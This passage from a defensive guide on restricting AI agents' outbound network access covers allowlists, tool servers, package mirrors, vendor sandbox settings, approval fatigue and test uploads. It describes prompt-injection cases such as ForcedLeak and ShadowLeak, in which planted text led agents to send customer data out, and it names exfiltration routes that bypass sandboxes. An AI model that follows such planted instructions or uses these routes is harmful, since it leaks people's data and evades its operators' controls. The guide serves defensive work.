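|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and the programs they start | Covers them | Covers them |
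| Built-in file tools | Doesn't cover them; permission rules apply instead | Doesn't cover them, because it applies only to processes from the shell tool |
| MCP tool servers | Doesn't cover them | Doesn't cover them |
| Automatic scripts | Doesn't cover hooks, which run at set points in a session | Doesn't cover processes from the setup steps |
| Where it works | macOS, Linux and Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 | GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs |
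| Default | Off | On, with a list of common package sources |

With either product, a tool server has whatever network access its machine allows. When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, where developers review the agent's changes. The warning shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. An upload through a tool server would not trigger this warning.

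Since April 2026, an organisation's administrators have been able to turn the firewall on for every repository and stop individual repositories from adding to the allowlist, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). By default, each repository still uses its own settings. The organisation-wide settings don't extend the firewall to tool servers.

Claude Code's permission rules apply to tool servers. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code checks these rules before any tool runs, so a company can forbid a particular tool. But once a tool is allowed to run, the rules don't control which hosts its server contacts.

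A company can close more of the gap by running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which was still in beta in November. Anthropic says this also restricts file tools, hooks and MCP servers. The runtime can also confine a single tool server. If its settings file is missing, the runtime starts with network access blocked.

None of these boundaries can confine a tool server on another company's computers. If the agent is allowed to contact that server, the server can forward whatever the agent sends it.

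### A separate allowlist for each tool server

Gupta points out in *Your AI Agent Has an Unsupervised Internet Connection* that a tool server makes its own outbound connections, while the agent chooses which tool to call and what to send it. An agent that follows planted instructions can therefore influence an upload even if it has no route to the internet. Gupta recommends sending every tool server's traffic through the same proxy as the agent's, blocking connections by default, and giving each server a separate, narrower allowlist.

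A shared list of allowed hosts would be easier to maintain, but it permits many more connections. Suppose an agent uses five tool servers, each of which needs two hosts that the others don't. A shared list lets every server reach all ten hosts, which makes 50 permitted connections instead of the ten that separate lists would allow. A tool server for an issue tracker, for example, could contact a storage service it has no reason to use.

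A separate list helps less when a tool has a broad purpose. A tool server that fetches any web page needs access to most of the web, so the company should keep customer data out of sessions that use it, or limit the server to exact addresses. A storage tool server needs access to files.example, where strangers also have accounts, so it should use the company's credential and refuse any that the agent supplies.

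Gupta also suggests inspecting what tool servers send. A call that normally contains 200 characters and suddenly contains 200 kilobytes deserves attention, although a size check would miss a short secret.

### Internal mirrors and caches

Companies often give an agent access to an internal package mirror, a server that keeps copies of public software. GitHub gives an internal package registry as its example of an organisation-wide allowlist entry. Using a mirror is usually safer than letting the agent contact dozens of public sites, but files can still leave through the mirror.

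1. The agent asks the mirror for a package.
2. If the mirror has no copy, it requests the package from a public registry.
3. The public registry receives the package name, which the agent chose.

When an agent requests a package through an internal mirror, its firewall records only a connection to an internal server. The package name can carry out a small amount of data, as a DNS query can. The company can prevent this by having the mirror copy approved packages on a schedule and refuse requests for any others. It should also give the agent a read-only login, because some registries accept uploads and may pass them on to other systems.

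Similarly, a web cache requests a page from the outside when it has no stored copy. Build servers, mail relays and chat systems that generate link previews can also contact outside hosts in response to an agent's request. The company should therefore list what each internal service on an agent's allowlist can contact, then do the same for those destinations until each chain ends or reaches the internet.

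Narrower allowlist entries help too. In Copilot's firewall, an entry for a domain also permits all its subdomains, whereas an entry for a URL permits only that host and path. A company can use a URL entry to let an agent read one project on a registry without giving it access to the rest.

### What the vendors' network settings cover

A customer can't install its own proxy in a vendor's cloud, so it depends on the vendor's settings. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* described four options for the sandbox where Claude runs code:

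- no network access
- package managers only
- package managers and domains the customer lists
- all domains, except those on Anthropic's legal blocklist

Anthropic claimed that turning network access off "eliminates this risk entirely", but added in a note that MCP connections could still communicate. The claim is reasonable for code in the sandbox but not for the whole product. Anthropic also gave two different defaults for Team plans on the same page, so a customer should check the actual setting.

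Other products have similar exceptions. Anthropic describes them for Claude for Government. Cassidy, which sells a platform for company agents, describes nearly the same ones. Neither description has a date.

| Product | What the network setting covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork, Team and Enterprise plans, November 2026 | Code execution | Web search, web fetch, MCP servers and the Chrome extension |
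| Claude Code cloud sessions, November 2026 | Most outbound traffic from the session | Connectors, GitHub traffic, and most hosts for which the environment stores a key |
| Claude for Government, undated | Shell commands, package installation and web fetch | Web search and connectors |
| Cassidy, undated | Code execution and file creation | Web search, web fetch and connectors |

Anthropic says that connector traffic in Claude Code's cloud sessions goes through Anthropic's servers instead of the session's own network. An agent can therefore still write to an outside service through a connector even if an administrator has set network access to "None".

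These exceptions vary in how much they allow. GitHub traffic from a Claude Code cloud session skips the allowlist, but a separate proxy limits API requests to the repositories attached to the session. Cowork's web fetch can open only search results and addresses the user has shared, which makes it a poor way to send out a large file.

The default list of allowed hosts for Claude Code's cloud sessions is very broad. In November it included all of amazonaws.com, Google's storage host and Cloudflare's storage domain, so an upload to a stranger's bucket could get through. A customer can fix this by turning off the "Allow package managers" option and listing only the hosts it needs.

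Anthropic gave administrators no way to push one allowlist to every employee's environments. An owner could create a shared environment with a strict list, but employees could still create their own. They could also widen access by storing an API key, which lets a session reach that API's host even if the allowlist doesn't include it.

PromptArmor lists separate settings for Claude's chat, local Claude Code, cloud Claude Code, local Codex and cloud Codex. A company that uses all five has to configure and test each one.

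### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode in February 2026. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026) describes it as an optional setting that uses fixed rules to turn off certain tools. As of December, it limited web browsing to cached pages, disabled Deep Research and agent mode, and stopped ChatGPT from downloading files. With Deep Research off, a leak like ShadowLeak would have had no agent to carry it out.

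Willison (2026) welcomed the fixed rules because planted text can't create exceptions to them. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attacker. That seems right, since OpenAI would otherwise have little reason to offer a mode that removes so many useful features.

Lockdown Mode doesn't change network access in Codex. In workspaces that administrators manage, it doesn't automatically disable connected apps, so administrators have to choose which apps and actions to leave on. OpenAI also introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for some features in ChatGPT and Codex, but these inform the user without blocking uploads.

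On personal and self-serve business accounts, users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. A company that needs consistent protection should use a managed workspace, where administrators assign the mode through a role.

### Running the agent on the company's network

Some vendors let customers run a hosted agent's tools on their own computers. In a self-hosted Claude Code environment, outbound traffic leaves through the company's network, so the company can apply its own firewall, proxy and broker. The company also becomes responsible for isolating sessions and managing Git credentials.

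Copilot's agent can run on a company's own machines too. GitHub's *Network configuration changes for Copilot coding agent now in effect* (2026) says the agent contacts a different host for Business, Enterprise and individual plans. A company on the Enterprise plan could block tasks that employees start from personal plans by allowing only the Enterprise host. But this rule wouldn't distinguish the company's tasks from those of another Enterprise customer.

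An agent's model may stay on the provider's servers even when the company moves the agent's code. Anthropic points out that Claude Code sends prompts and the files Claude reads to Anthropic or another model provider, with or without a sandbox. Connectors may also still send data from the vendor's servers, so the company should check where they run.

Cowork's built-in browser, by contrast, sends its traffic from the employee's computer, even when the employee directs the session from a phone. The company's proxy can restrict that traffic if the computer's connections pass through it.

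### What a customer can verify

A company can test a vendor's settings by having the agent try to send a harmless file to an outside server that the company owns. It should repeat the test with every tool the agent has, since the connectors may allow a transfer that the code sandbox blocks. It should also wait until any changes to the settings have taken effect. Changes to a Claude Code cloud environment reach running sessions within about a minute, but changes to Cowork's network settings apply only to new sessions.

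| What the company wants to know | Evidence it can get | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a setting blocks an unapproved host | Its own test upload | That the setting will work the same way next month |
| Which tools the agent used | Activity records from the vendor | That the records are complete |
| Which files the agent read | Logs from the company's document store or mailbox | That the service logs every read |
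| Whether data left the vendor's cloud another way | Usually none | The vendor's isolation and monitoring |

Anthropic lets owners of Team and Enterprise plans export Cowork's tool calls, file access and approval decisions to their own monitoring systems. OpenAI offers compliance records to eligible Enterprise and Edu customers. In a beta for macOS and Windows, companies can also run their own security sensor inside Cowork's local virtual machine, but they cannot run one inside cloud sessions.

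The document store's log is useful because it doesn't come from the agent's vendor. A CASB in API mode can search these logs for unusual reads. If the vendor's records show 20 file reads and the document store's log shows 2,000, the company should investigate the difference.

A contract can cover some of what the company can't test. It could require the vendor to report any flaw that may have exposed customer data, keep records of outbound connections, announce changes to what a network setting covers, and give an independent auditor access to its controls. In the ShadowLeak case, prompt notice of the early August fix would have let customers start checking their mailbox logs about six weeks before Radware's announcement. These terms can't bring back a file that has already been sent, and small customers may not be able to negotiate them.

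### Test upload 4

The agent runs in Claude Code on an employee's laptop with the built-in sandbox on. A tool server runs outside the sandbox, and the company hasn't approved the API that will receive the customer list.

1. The agent calls the tool server and passes it the list. This isn't a shell command, so the sandbox doesn't check it.
2. Claude Code applies its permission rules. If they allow the tool, or the employee approves the call, the tool server receives the list.
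3. The tool server connects to the unapproved API with its own network access.
4. The upload succeeds unless a control on the tool server's traffic blocks it.

The right repair depends on where the tool server runs.

| Location of the tool server | How to block the upload |
|---|---|
| On the laptop, started by Claude Code | Run all of Claude Code inside a boundary with default deny |
| On the laptop, started separately | Confine the tool server itself, or send the laptop's traffic through a proxy that blocks the API |
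| On a company server | Give that server its own default-deny allowlist |
| In a supplier's cloud | Don't let the agent contact it, or keep the customer list away from the agent |

When an agent uses a supplier's tool server, the company can approve the connection to that server but can't control where the server connects next. A contract may forbid the supplier from forwarding the list, but only the supplier's network can block the upload.

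### Test upload 5

A hosted agent reads the customer list through a connector to the company's document store. It can then send the list out through code in the vendor's sandbox, a web tool or another connector. The table covers the case where the vendor's network setting applies only to code execution, as in Cowork.

| Remedy | Upload by code | Upload through a web tool | Upload through a connector |
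|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off network access for code | Blocks it | Has no effect | Has no effect |
| Turn off web tools | Has no effect | Blocks it | Has no effect |
| Make connectors read-only | Has no effect | Has no effect | Blocks it, though a search query could still carry a little data |
| Use a CASB in API mode | May detect the earlier read | May detect the earlier read | May detect the earlier read |
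| Run the agent's code on the company's network | Lets the company's proxy block it | Helps only if the web tool runs there too | Helps only if the connector runs there too |
| Keep the list out of the agent's reach | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it |

The first three remedies together would stop the agent from uploading the customer list, but they would also stop it from saving legitimate work. The company can let the agent save that work by allowing one connector to write to a private folder in the company's own document store, with sharing turned off. If the agent doesn't need the customer list for its task, removing its access to the list is simpler and doesn't depend on the vendor's network settings.

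## Writing and maintaining the allowlist

A default-deny control blocks only what its allowlist leaves out, so a carelessly written list can make even a well-placed firewall or proxy ineffective. A list that is too broad can let files leave through entries nobody needed, and one that is too narrow blocks legitimate work and leads people to look for ways around it.

Few people could write a good allowlist from memory, because an agent chooses its tools and sites while it works. As of May 2026, OpenAI was warning Codex customers that finding the right domains might take "some trial and error".

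### From recorded traffic to a policy

*Egress Control for AI Agents*, a practitioner's guide last reviewed in August 2026, recommends starting from the agent's real traffic. With a review of refusals at the end, the process has four steps:

1. The company runs the agent on typical tasks while the proxy logs every destination and blocks nothing.
2. Somebody who knows the task goes through the log and removes every destination the task doesn't need.
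3. The company turns the remaining entries into a policy and enforces it.
4. The same person reviews the refusals, daily at first, and decides whether each one came from a missing entry, a mistake by the agent or a possible attack.

Recording is risky because the proxy doesn't block any uploads while it records. If the agent reads text planted by an attacker that week, it could send the customer list to the attacker's server, which would then appear in the log as one more destination to approve. Using invented invoices and customer records protects the real data, and checking each logged destination by hand should keep the attacker's server off the allowlist.

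The recording also has to be long enough to include rare needs. Suppose one invoice in 50 is in a foreign currency, so the agent has to look up an exchange rate. If the invoices are independent, the chance that 100 invoices include no such lookup is 0.98^100, or about 13%. With 300 invoices it is about 0.2%. Year-end tasks may not come up at all, so somebody has to add their destinations by hand.

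Many logged destinations, such as servers that collect usage statistics, are unnecessary. According to the guide, agents should usually have access to package registries only while the company builds their software. If the company installs the packages in advance, it can leave the registries off the allowlist.

### A policy for an invoice agent

Suppose an agent reads supplier invoices from a mailbox, matches them with purchase orders, drafts entries in the accounting system and files the originals. Its policy might look like this (the names and dates are invented).

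| Destination | Account | Method | Credential | Data that may leave | Owner | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mail.example, invoice mailbox | Company's | GET | Read-only token | Message identifiers | Accounts payable | 15 July 2027 |
| model.example, path for model replies | Company's | POST | Key that the proxy adds | Invoices and purchase orders | AI platform team | 15 April 2027 |
| ledger.example, purchase orders | Company's | GET | Agent's own token | Order numbers | Accounts payable | 15 July 2027 |
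| ledger.example, draft entries | Company's | POST | Same token, with no right to approve payments | Supplier, invoice number, date and amount | Accounts payable | 15 July 2027 |
| files.example, invoice folder | Company's | PUT | Token that can't change sharing settings | Original invoices | Records manager | 15 July 2027 |
| rates.example, one exact address | None | GET | None | Nothing | Treasury | 15 April 2027 |
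| Everything else | Any | None | None | Nothing | Security team | Never |

A DNS allowlist can enforce only the host names in this table, and the other limits need the proxy, tenant and content controls described earlier. Filling in every column is still useful because a reviewer can then see which limits the company intended but doesn't yet enforce.

The entry for model.example allows the path for model replies but not the provider's file storage, which was the route out in the Cowork case. If an invoice contains planted instructions, the agent might still write a false draft entry, which a person should catch before payment. But as long as the proxy rejects other credentials, the policy leaves a stranger no obvious place to receive the customer list.

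The entries expire mid-month because invoices tend to pile up at the end of the month, when an expired entry would do the most harm. The owner should get a warning two weeks ahead and renew the entry only if the agent still uses it. *Egress Control for AI Agents* also recommends keeping the list in version control beside the agent's code, so that somebody reviews each change and the history shows who made it.

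### Why lists grow

Consider a hypothetical coding task that needs 25 hosts, each of which is on the list with an independent probability of 0.99. The chance that the task meets at least one block is:

1 − 0.99^25 ≈ 0.22

So about 22% of tasks would hit a block, even though the list contains 99% of the hosts they need. Reducing that to 5% would require each host to have a probability of about 0.998 of being on the list. The invoice agent needs only five hosts, so at 0.99 each, about 4.9% of its tasks would hit a block.

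Missing hosts probably aren't independent. A registry and its download server may both be missing, for instance, so fewer tasks would be blocked, but each of those might be blocked several times. The calculation also fits varied work better than repeated work, because a repeated task stops failing once somebody adds its missing hosts.

A team that runs 100 such tasks a day would be interrupted about 22 times, and its administrator might be tempted to permit whole domains. Claude Code users have done something similar with the rules that let it run shell commands without asking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule by hand as of June. Many of these rules covered a whole language interpreter, such as Python, which in practice permits almost any command.

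Temporary exceptions relieve some of this pressure. Superconductor's *Network sandboxing*, an undated post about a product for running coding agents, describes three choices when an agent tries to reach a blocked domain: keep blocking it, allow it for the project, or allow it for the current ticket. An exception for one ticket lets the work continue without adding the domain to the permanent allowlist.

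### Exact names, wildcards and presets

Listing exact domain names permits the fewest destinations. CodeRabbit's *Network requirements* recommends exact names to customers of its code review software, because a wildcard would permit more of CodeRabbit's subdomains than the software needs. But an entry that looks exact can still cover more than one name. The table compares Docker's *Policies*, for its agent sandboxes, with GitHub's *Network Permissions*, for agents in automated GitHub workflows. Both date from May 2026.

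| Entry | Docker | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| files.example | That name only | That name and all its subdomains |
| *.files.example | Subdomains only | Subdomains and files.example itself |

A company that copied its list from Docker to GitHub would therefore permit more hosts, possibly including strangers' accounts, without changing a character.

Presets are lists that a vendor has already written. As of May 2026, Codex offered "None", "Common dependencies" and "All", while Docker offered "Locked Down", "Balanced" and "Open". The middle option of each lets an agent download common software with little configuration. Vendors choose the hosts on these lists mainly for downloads, but many of the hosts also accept uploads, as PromptArmor pointed out that month.

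| Host that companies often allow | Why an agent needs it | What else it can permit |
|---|---|---|
| npm's registry | To install JavaScript packages | Publishing a package from a free account |
| github.com | To copy code | Posting to a public repository |
| docs.google.com | To read shared documents | Submitting answers to a stranger's form |
| Any name under amazonaws.com | To reach one storage bucket | Uploading to any customer's bucket |

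Codex's preset includes npm and GitHub. As of July 2026, the default list in Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* included hosts that the monitoring services Datadog and Sentry run to receive logs and error reports from other people's programs.

PromptArmor suggests questions to ask before adding any host. Can a stranger register a name under the same domain? Can a stranger supply an API key that sends the data to their own account, or create a form that collects it? Does someone the company has no reason to trust control the domain? If any answer is yes, the company needs a narrower entry or a control that checks the account.

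Companies also need to know how their own entries combine with the vendor's. Codex adds a customer's domains to its preset, whereas version 2.5 of the code editor Cursor replaced its defaults with the administrator's list. OpenAI says it will keep updating the Codex preset, so the list may grow without the customer noticing. It is safer to start from an empty list and add only the hosts the agent needs. GitHub's presets for single programming languages are a reasonable compromise for an agent with a narrow task, such as running Python tests.

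### A trusted domain that expired

An allowlist entry that was safe when added can become dangerous later, for example if the domain's registration expires. In September 2025, Noma Security published ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. Text planted in a sales enquiry could make an agent send those records to an outside server. SecurityWeek reported that Salesforce had let the registration of one domain on its trusted list expire, so anyone could have registered it and received the records there. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw's severity score as 9.4.

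According to The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce regained the expired domain and began to enforce a list of trusted URLs on its agents' output. The dates in ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* put the start of enforcement at 8 September, six weeks after Salesforce learned of the flaw. Enforcement alone wouldn't have been enough if the expired domain had stayed on the list.

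This suggests that no entry should outlast the company's reason to trust whoever controls the domain. A company should remove its own domain from every allowlist before giving up the registration. It can also set each entry to expire before the domain's registration does, and check daily for changes of ownership. A subdomain can similarly become unsafe when a company cancels a cloud service but leaves a DNS record that another customer can take over.

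TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* warned that the change required Salesforce customers' administrators to add every outside domain their agents needed or face disruption. A deadline like that encourages people to approve too much, and a log of recent traffic would help them avoid approving domains their agents don't need.

A properly registered domain can also be a poor choice for the allowlist. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses docs.google.com, one of the hosts PromptArmor warns about, as its example of a trusted URL.

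### Who approves exceptions

The quickest way to handle a new destination is to ask the user. As of June 2026, Claude Code's sandbox asked the first time a command needed a domain that wasn't on the allowlist. Under Anthropic's instructions from October 2025, the user could deny the request, allow it once or allow it permanently. The user knows what the task is for but also wants it finished, and so may approve a domain too readily.

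Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported earlier. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence of this loss of attention, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue". Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

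The testers' own files weren't at risk, which may have made them careless, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing prompts with the classifier. Even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so people do seem to consider some questions. A company should ask for approval rarely, and about things the person can judge. "Send 4,000 customer names to newsletter.example?" is much easier to judge than a long shell command. A boundary that handles routine cases also reduces the number of questions. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

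The alternative is to refuse the request and have somebody else decide whether to change the list.

| | Asking the user | Refusal under a central policy |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a decision | Seconds | Hours or days |
| Who decides | The person who wants the task finished | Somebody without that incentive |
| Likely mistake | Approving without reading | Delaying legitimate work until people find a workaround |
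| What remains afterwards | Perhaps a permanent entry the company doesn't know about | An entry with an owner and an expiry date |

For an agent that can read sensitive data, central refusal is the better default. Anthropic similarly recommends that administrators set an absolute boundary when users lack the technical knowledge to judge an exception. Two people should normally approve a new entry. The data's owner decides whether the recipient may have the data, and a security engineer writes the narrowest rule that works. The engineer alone could approve an exception for reading public documentation. If the company can't answer requests within about a working day, it should expect people to move the task to an agent with fewer restrictions.

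Claude Code's `allowManagedDomainsOnly` setting blocks unlisted domains without prompting and ignores entries that developers add themselves. Without it, Claude Code merges the developer's list with the company's. As of June 2026, developers could still exempt particular commands from the sandbox, and no setting prevented this, so the company also needed a firewall outside the sandbox.

### What to log

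*Egress Control for AI Agents* recommends recording the time, the agent or tool server, the destination, the decision and the rule that matched. It suggests storing the size and a hash (a short value computed from the content) of each request body, because a log of full bodies would duplicate all the sensitive data the agent had sent. An investigator can use the hash to check whether a known file left. The hash matches only if the body is identical to the file, so it won't identify a file that the agent edited or sent inside a larger message.

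Companies should also log the policy version and, where the proxy can see it, an identifier for the receiving account. They should log permitted requests as well as refusals, since test upload 3 may be among the permitted ones. Web addresses need care when logged because they can contain tokens or customer data.

The guide suggests storing the full body of any request the proxy blocks. This helps investigators, but blocked requests are also the most likely to contain secrets, so the company should let few people see the stored bodies and delete them soon.

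Docker's log groups requests by host and shows a count for each. A high count can mislead a reviewer, because it may come from one agent retrying 40 times rather than from 40 tasks that need the host. The number of separate tasks that were blocked is a better measure.

### Testing the blocks

A company can keep a set of test uploads with the allowlist and run them after every change to the policy or the agent's software. It should also run them on a schedule, because vendors change their defaults. For the invoice agent, a harmless file with a recognisable marker is enough.

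| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Sample invoice to the company's invoice folder | Allowed |
| The same file to an outside server the company owns | Refused |
| The same file to a second account at files.example | Refused |
| The same file to the outside server through each tool server | Refused |
| Invented customer records to the invoice folder | Refused, if content inspection is on |

Each refusal should also produce a log entry and, where the policy requires one, an alert. Before testing, the company should confirm from an unrestricted machine that the outside server accepts the file, because an upload that fails only because the server is down doesn't test the policy.

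### Stopping the agent automatically

An alert doesn't stop an upload, and people may respond slowly, as OpenAI's staff did in the September incident. An agent that stays online after a refusal can also try another tool, host or account.

Repeated attempts matter most for controls that sometimes make mistakes. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 16% of the time in three attempts and 69% of the time in 20. Auto mode stops the agent after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session and asks the user what to do. If no user is available, it ends the process.

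Stopping the agent at the first refusal would be safer, but in the example with 25 hosts it would halt 22% of tasks. The company can instead match the response to the request. An attempt to send customer records to an unlisted host, or to use another company's credential, should stop the agent at once, but a request for a missing software package need not stop it until the third refusal. The company should stop the agent from outside, by closing its connections at the proxy and revoking its tokens, and keep its container so that somebody can investigate.

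### Agents that need the open web

A strict list suits the invoice agent because its work hardly changes. A research agent may open 40 sites for one question and none of them for the next, so nobody could list them in advance. A short list would make it nearly useless, and its users would probably switch to another tool.

Open access is risky even when the research agent needs it. Anthropic warns that any isolation that permits network egress can still leak data the agent can read, so it matters whether the agent needs private data at all. If it only compares public prices, the company can let it browse widely in an environment with no customer records or credentials.

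Another option is to give the agent cached copies of web pages, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. The site's owner receives no request, so the agent can't send them data in the URL. This works only if the cache returns an error for a page it doesn't have, instead of fetching it. The agent also can't submit forms, read pages behind a login or check up-to-date prices, which rules out some research.

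When a task needs both private data and the web, the company can divide it between two agents. An example is finding out whether any of the company's software suppliers had a serious outage this year.

1. The private agent reads the supplier contracts. It has a strict list and can't browse.
2. It passes the suppliers' names to the browsing agent, which has no access to the contracts.
3. The browsing agent searches the web and returns a date and a source for each outage, in a fixed format.
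4. The private agent compares those dates with the contracts and writes the report.

The supplier names still leave the private side, and they may be confidential. A person should approve them, or the company can add enough unrelated names that the search reveals little. Fixed code should check the format of messages in both directions, because a free-text question could leak a whole contract.

The answer can also contain planted text. Anthropic points out that trusting a sub-agent's output more than raw web pages may create a new weakness. The private agent should treat the answer as untrusted, and its strict allowlist limits the damage if it is misled. Some work is hard to split this way, such as an investigation in which each private document suggests the next search. A person may then have to approve each search, which is manageable for ten searches but not for several hundred.
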